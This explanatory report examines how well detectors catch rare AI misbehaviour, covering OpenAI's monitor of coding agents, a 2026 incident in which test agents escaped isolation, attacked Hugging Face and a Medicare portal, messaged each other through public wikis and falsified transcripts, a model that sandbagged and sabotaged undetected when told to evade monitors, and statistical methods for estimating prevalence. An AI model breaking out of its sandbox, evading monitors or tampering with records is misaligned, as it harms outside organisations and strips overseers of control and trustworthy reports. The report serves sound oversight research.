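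Some misbehaviour cannot be checked against outside facts. Whether a reply is flattering, manipulative or subtly biased is a judgement about the text, and a second judge has only the same text to go on. Requiring monitors to quote passages adds no new information, and in tests by Yang and colleagues it increased false alarms most where suspicious passages were easy to quote. Intent cannot be checked against outside facts either. A hidden test can prove that a program is broken and a log can prove that an agent deleted a file, but neither can show whether the agent meant harm or made a mistake.

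## What have detectors on real traffic caught and missed?

OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents has scanned tens of millions of transcripts and raised few enough serious alerts for people to check, but nobody knows how much misbehaviour it missed. The best-documented incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, is little help in estimating this, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on a different kind of work and staff let the agents continue after earlier warnings.

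### Few alerts in tens of millions of transcripts

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor as OpenAI presented it in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, reads each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the user's messages and the agent's chain of thought, commands and results. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity, and people then review those sessions.

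In five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing for misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, no more than about 0.01% of transcripts raised a moderate alert. This figure is approximate because one conversation may include several transcripts. False alarms can't outnumber alerts, so the false-positive rate at this severity was also about 0.01% or lower. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 100,000 false alarms on 10 million transcripts.

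The monitor's false-positive rate is therefore at most about a third of the limit calculated earlier for 50% precision at 0.035% prevalence and 90% recall.

The review load is also small. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which one person could check in a little over an hour at ten minutes each. Serious cases take longer to investigate, and the count excludes any lower-severity alerts. Still, the small load gives some support to Guan and colleagues' anecdotal remark that false positives had not been a big bottleneck for OpenAI's monitors.

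Some of the alerts led to improvements. In one case, an agent that had been denied access kept trying to get around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

### How much could the monitor have missed?

With so few alerts, the monitor can have caught only a limited amount of misbehaviour. The table shows the best possible results at different prevalences, assuming exactly 10 million transcripts and 1,000 alerts.

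| Prevalence of moderate misbehaviour | Bad transcripts | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.035% | 3,500 | 29% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 100% | 10% |

Either fewer than about one transcript in 10,000 contains misbehaviour of this severity, or the monitor misses some of it. With 50 million transcripts and a prevalence of 0.035%, the monitor could have caught at most 6% of the misbehaviour. Some alerts came from deliberate tests, so both limits are lower for misbehaviour that nobody staged.

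The main evidence for high recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, and found incidents they had not reported. But employees probably report the most conspicuous cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bad transcripts were conspicuous, and a monitor caught all of those and a tenth of the rest. Its recall would be only 19%, but if employees reported only conspicuous cases, it would still have flagged every case they reported.

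The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported only ten cases and the monitor had caught them all, that result would still be consistent with a monitor that misses up to 26% of similar cases.

OpenAI also ran a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and the company's latest monitor scored perfectly. OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier than real use in several ways, and said it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on open-ended traffic.

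The absence of alerts at the highest severity has the same limitation. With perfect recall, zero alerts in 10 million transcripts would put the rate of such behaviour below about three in 10 million. If the monitor catches only a tenth of these cases, the upper bound rises to about three in a million, which would allow up to 30 unnoticed cases in that traffic.

### The Hugging Face attack

An incident can go unnoticed because a detector reads the transcript but fails to flag it (a miss) or because no detector reads the transcript (a coverage gap). People may also receive an alert and let the work continue. A more capable detector directly fixes only misses.

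In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but many looked for ways to cheat, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

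OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team | Further unauthorised access followed in June |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A security monitoring tool | Staff traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
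| 5 July | Agents had controlled an internal service since 26 June | An alert after the service failed | Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems | A security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours |

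The alert of 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders found that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the alert of 5 July, responders fixed the flaws they had found, but the managers responsible for incident response did not grasp why the agents' communication mattered. A detector with higher recall would not have changed either decision.

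OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 19 July, almost eight days after agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert was triggered by separate activity against OpenAI's systems. OpenAI staff connected the two only the next day, when they found stolen credentials and exchanged information with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's programme for monitoring chains of thought largely did not cover the attack, because it had focused on internal coding work rather than on research tests like this one. According to Tarre, less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the coding monitor's coverage in March, but that figure does not measure coverage of agents in research tests.

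The misbehaviour was not rare within the test. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, 6% of them took part in the unauthorised communication. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have flagged about 1,080 of those participants and 188 other agents, a precision of 85%.

However, a 1% false-positive rate may be optimistic for this work. The agents' assigned task was to exploit software, so a transcript from an honest agent would also have looked like an attack. OpenAI says that its customer safeguards against hacking would have flagged the agents' work in these tests as unsafe. But that flag would not distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking Hugging Face, since both involve hacking.

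### Incidents that came to light later

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach about eight weeks later, in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review past training and evaluation work. It notified the government on 10 September. The government's systems had not detected the breach either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why.

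OpenAI's delay most likely came from a gap in coverage, since its monitoring had not focused on training and evaluation work. But a monitor could also have read the transcript and missed the breach, so the case is weak evidence about recall. The further delay between mid-August and 10 September was unrelated to detection, because OpenAI already knew about the activity. It later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

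People outside OpenAI noticed another case first, as far as the public timeline shows. OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki to exchange messages. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents over roughly two months. According to Willison's timeline, the activity began on 24 May, and a human moderator started removing the pages on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, then stopped almost entirely on 22 June. Willison presumes OpenAI shut them down. If so, someone there had noticed by then, but whether a monitor alerted them is unclear.

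PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* describes more than ten other websites that agents used in a similar way. OpenAI had not disclosed them, but it may have detected them.

These cases are a biased sample because misbehaviour that affects another organisation leaves traces outsiders can find, while an agent that falsifies an internal experiment leaves none outside the company. Counting publicly known incidents therefore can't measure a monitor's recall, for much the same reason that counting employee reports can't.

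### Would a monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the monitor would have needed to flag only one of the hundreds of agents that took part over several days, and the agents often described their intentions openly in their chains of thought.

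But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved the recall of its reviews for this kind of behaviour. It does not give the false-positive rate at which the monitor would have caught the activity. It also gives no false-positive rate for its preliminary finding that another safeguard, a model that reviews risky commands before an agent runs them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested. METR's investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or check the claims in the company's report.

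METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 real transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, for places where an agent had falsified part of the record. The model found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but the investigators later came across several it had missed. They attribute the misses mainly to the complexity of the activity. Nobody labelled all the transcripts by hand, so the search's recall is unknown.

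The measured rate also depended on how misbehaviour was defined. One search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the test's scoring, and found around 50%.

METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

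The record that a monitor reads may itself be unreliable. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, whereas METR reports altered tool outputs in the transcripts it received. These alterations were small experiments and easy to recognise, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI has since expanded monitoring to training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

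This rule addresses the failure of 27 June, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose the monitor reads a million research transcripts a day and 0.01% of the innocent ones trigger a page. Staff would receive about 100 false pages a day and could spend up to 50 hours on them, and every one they failed to clear in time would interrupt an experiment. OpenAI says it is often hard to tell cheating from a legitimate shortcut in training, so research work may also produce more false alarms than ordinary coding.

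### When the agent's reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what it writes there. According to Forkast, Astra scored 60.9% on this kind of control and Sol scored 16.1%. OpenAI called the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

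When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. These adversarial tests do not show that Astra does this in ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in its reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

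Lower monitorability makes Astra's record on real tasks harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them, while it flagged 40 of Astra's tasks, with no false alarms for either model. Astra might have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor's recall still at 80%, or in 100 tasks, with recall down to 40%. Some real improvement is likely given OpenAI's other tests, but its size can't be determined from the number of flags alone.

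Losing evidence matters most at the strict thresholds needed to detect rare misbehaviour. In the normal-distribution model used earlier, d is the number of standard deviations between the average scores of bad and innocent cases.

| d | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 4 | 95% | 61% |
| 3 | 75% | 24% |

If less revealing reasoning reduced d from 5 to 4, a test at a 1% false-positive rate would show only a small drop in recall. At 0.01%, the monitor would go from missing one bad case in ten to missing about four in ten. To regain its earlier recall, the detector would need another standard deviation of separation. OpenAI's monitorability scores do not convert into d, so the actual loss could be smaller or larger.

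Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI now also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. This closes a gap in coverage, but the chain of thought still lacks some evidence it used to contain. Monitors can still read the agent's commands and their results, but Guan and colleagues found in their tests that these were much weaker evidence. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

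## Can the frequency of rare misbehaviour be measured with an imperfect detector?

An operator who knows a detector's error rates can subtract the expected errors and estimate roughly how many transcripts are bad, even if the detector is too unreliable to identify which ones. But when misbehaviour is rare, the operator has to know the false-positive rate very precisely, and mistaken or disputed labels can make that impossible.

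### Subtracting the expected errors

With prevalence π, recall t and false-positive rate f as before, the share of all cases that a detector flags, q, is

q = πt + (1 − π)f = f + π(t − f)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

Prevalence is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' work.

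Suppose that 500 of 1,000,000 transcripts are bad, a true rate of 0.05%, and that the detector has 90% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate. It flags 450 bad transcripts and 1,999 others, so the raw flag rate is 0.245%, about five times too high, and only 18% of the flags are correct. The operator can recover the true rate of 0.05% by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flag rate and dividing by 0.898, which is the recall minus the false-positive rate. The operator then knows that about 500 transcripts are bad, but not which ones.

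Sometimes a raw rate is nearly right because false positives and false negatives cancel. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended titles were really in a catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. For rare misbehaviour, the errors seldom cancel, because there are far more innocent cases to flag wrongly than bad ones to miss.

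### How precisely must the operator know the error rates?

In the example, a small mistake about the false-positive rate ruins the estimate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---:|---:|
| 0.15% | 0.106% |
| 0.19% | 0.061% |
| 0.20% (correct) | 0.050% |
| 0.21% | 0.039% |
| 0.25% | −0.006% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the assumed false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in recall matter much less. Assuming 80% recall instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.05% to 0.056%.

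Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 points takes about 31,000 correctly labelled innocent cases, and measuring it to within 0.01 points takes about 770,000. People who can label 31,000 cases might do better to label a random sample of that size and count the bad cases without using the detector. They would expect to find about 15, and the 95% margin of error on the rate would be about 0.025 points, half as wide as the margin from the correction. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set of labels for measuring error rates can in principle serve for many models, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them.

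Published corrections often rest on far fewer labels. In the catalogue study, the false-positive rate for one collection was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any flag rate below 3.2% gave an estimate of zero. With 94 examples, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

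Low recall also makes the true rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluates AI agents carrying out transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. In one part of the study, the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate there.

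Checking a sample of the flags takes much less work than measuring the false-positive rate directly. If P is the precision found by checking, prevalence is qP/t. In the example, checking 1,000 of the 2,449 flags would turn up about 184 real cases. If recall is known to be 90%, that puts prevalence between roughly 0.044% and 0.057%, a narrower range than 31,000 labels gave before. Recall is then the hard part to measure, because only one in 20,000 unflagged transcripts is bad and people can't find the misses by reading at random.

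This method can be applied to OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning. According to AEI, a US think tank, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall, and it flagged 4.8% of responses from OpenAI's o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5. Multiplying these flag rates by the precision and dividing by the recall would give estimated true rates of 4.6% and 2.0%. But precision falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer. If the 81% was right for o3 and the false-positive rate was the same for both models, only about 55% of the flags on GPT-5 would be correct, and its true rate would be 1.4%.

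### Sampling where misbehaviour is likely

A random sample contains so few bad cases that most of the labelling effort goes to harmless ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, avoids this problem when it estimates the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. Every day, Pinterest samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model then labels the sampled items according to the written policy.

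Pinterest has to correct the estimate for the deliberate bias towards risky items. If two items have equal views but one has ten times the risk score, Pinterest is ten times as likely to draw that item but gives it a tenth of the weight. The risk score therefore affects the estimate's precision but not its average value. Even items with very low scores can be selected, so the sample can include violations that the safety model missed.

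In three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6, 11 and 11. In a simulation, weighting by the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Weighting by the score's fourth power raised violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary weighting, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. An AI company could sample transcripts in the same way, using a cheap monitor's scores to choose which ones a stronger model or a person reads.

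Better sampling does not remove labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate overstates the rate by 90%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. People label a random part of the same daily sample to estimate the error rates, because errors may be more common on risky or widely viewed content than on a convenient test set. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't judge how large the remaining error is.

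### When the labels are wrong or disputed

Pinterest's policy experts found that the labeller's false positives were typically borderline and rarely plainly innocent. The company still counts them as errors because the measurement has to follow the written policy. But since these errors are mostly borderline cases, the false-positive rate depends heavily on where the policy draws the line.

Disagreement between experts limits how low a false-positive rate a test can show. Suppose that experts label 100,000 transcripts innocent, but a second group would call 50 of them misbehaviour. A detector that flags 40 of those 50 and nothing else has a false-positive rate of 0.04% by the first group's labels and zero by the second's. At 0.035% prevalence, the rate must be no higher than 0.03% for half the flags to be correct, so the detector fails by the first group's labels. More transcripts would make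 the 0.04% estimate more precise but wouldn't settle which group is right.

The prevalence is just as uncertain. If 0.05% of transcripts are clearly bad and another 0.05% are borderline, the true rate is 0.05% or 0.1%, depending on whether the borderline ones count as misbehaviour.

Ordinary human labels are not nearly accurate enough for such a test. Pinterest compared several labellers with its experts in two policy areas. A single professional reviewer's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points above the lowest rate in one area and 1.3 points above it in the other, so that reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% and 1.3% of innocent items. These test sets may be harder than daily traffic, but at 0.05% prevalence, even a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would mark about twenty innocent cases as bad for every real one. A majority vote of three such reviewers would cut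 the false-positive rate to about 0.03% if their errors were independent, but reviewers are likely to make the same errors on borderline cases.

Asking people to reread only the flagged cases corrects many wrong labels but biases the results in the detector's favour. Labels can change only where the detector disagreed with them, so bad cases that both the detector and the first reviewer missed stay mislabelled. Reviewers may also defer to the detector. In the catalogue study, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that this would pull people towards that verdict.

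Recall also depends on how borderline cases are counted. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that its monitor of internal coding agents caught 97.6% of 21 transcripts that people had rated severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. It caught 69% of another 63 that people considered borderline for that level. Counting all 84 as bad would put recall at about 76%. OpenAI reports the clear and borderline cases separately, which is more informative than a single recall figure.

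### Forecasting rates before a model's release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, June 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. GPT-5 Thinking, with reasoning set to high, then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, they used the same grader to measure how often it misbehaved in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

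Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate measured later. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For harmful content whose measured rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right in 7.

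The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming its rates would match GPT-5.2's, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that they would be. But the forecasts were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. The main cause was probably the simulated environment, not a change in what users asked. When the researchers compared only simulations, to remove the effect of the environment, the largest error fell to a factor of about 2.5.

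Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. When the imitating model lacked this access, the rate was 11.6%.

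### How rare a new behaviour could the audit find?

The researchers also searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour not on their list and found none. They conclude that no new kind occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The limit assumes that the audit can be counted on to notice a behaviour only if the sample contains at least ten examples of it. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations would be expected 20 times in 700,000, and the probability of fewer than ten examples is about 0.5%. If there are up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, the total risk of missing at least one rises to 5%.

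This calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times. If it detected only half of the examples and still needed ten detections, the limit would double to about 0.006%. If it detected one in ten, the limit would be 0.03%. The audit would have caught calculator hacking when it first appeared, in GPT-5.1, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

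A test of OpenAI's monitor for coding agents gives some idea of how well a monitor catches unfamiliar misbehaviour. OpenAI removed each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and checked whether it still caught cases of that kind. The monitor rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher, the level that people mainly review. The ChatGPT audit worked differently, so its recall could be better or worse, but perfect recall is a strong assumption.

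### The forecast and the outcome share a grader

Williams and colleagues say that their rates come from fixed grading procedures, which OpenAI has validated but which may be imperfect. They do not correct the rates for grader error. The same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome, so agreement between the two does not show that either is right.

False alarms that occur in both the simulation and real use can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 20 of every 100,000 innocent ones. If the simulation contains 1 bad reply per 100,000 and real use contains 10, the grader will flag about 21 and 29 replies per 100,000. The forecast will seem to be off by a factor of 1.4 when it is really off by a factor of 10. If the grader misses some kind of deception altogether, both measured rates for that kind will be zero and the forecast will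 look perfect.

The measured rates do put an upper limit on false alarms. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, the graders flagged fewer than 20 replies per 100,000 in ten of the 20 categories, so their false-positive rates in those categories were below about 0.02%. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can check chat replies and rarely flag innocent ones, but most of its flags could still be wrong. For extremism, the measured rate was 4.6 per 100,000, so a false-positive rate of 0.003% would make about two-thirds of the flags false.

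Grader errors can also differ between models, so one set of error rates may not apply to all of them. The GPT-5.5 system card reports a higher estimated rate of invented facts than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives in this category and may affect the two models differently. On a separate test with difficult prompts, GPT-5.5 also appeared to do worse on hate speech. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

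To validate the graders, people would have to check a random sample of flags in each category and for each model, and measure recall on bad replies found without using the graders.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore repeated the simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They tested five OpenAI models on 19 categories and compared the results with rates from private traffic.

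The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but usually not to tell whether a new model is somewhat better than the last. In the main study, which used three of the models, predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

Errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll put them at about 37 times the errors in other categories. The size of the gap is uncertain, because that figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. Larger errors in these six categories make sense, because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

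GPT-5 Thinking graded both the public and the private conversations, so this comparison does not validate the grader either. In a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the first judge's errors. The ranking could also be correct even if every rate were several times too high.

### Extrapolating to failures that a test has not produced

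A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test prompts may appear in a million real ones. By the rule of three, seeing no cases in 1,000 prompts rules out only rates above about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces the behaviour, even when that probability is tiny.

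They found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If 1 in n prompts has a probability above p, then −log p falls by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

As an invented example, suppose that the worst 1 in 100 prompts produces the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the forecast assumes that it halves again with each tenfold increase in rarity, which gives 10⁻² for the worst 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst 1 in 100,000. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably not produce the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it about one time in ten.

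When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the single worst prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested it only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. New tools or new kinds of user could produce failures that the trend does not predict.

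Most of these experiments also needed no detector, because the researchers calculated the probability of a particular sentence or keyword directly from the model. Sabotage and deception have no fixed wording, so a developer would have to sample many replies to each prompt and have a detector grade them. The forecast would then depend on the ten prompts with the most flags, and a few innocent prompts whose replies the detector repeatedly misjudges could fill all ten places.
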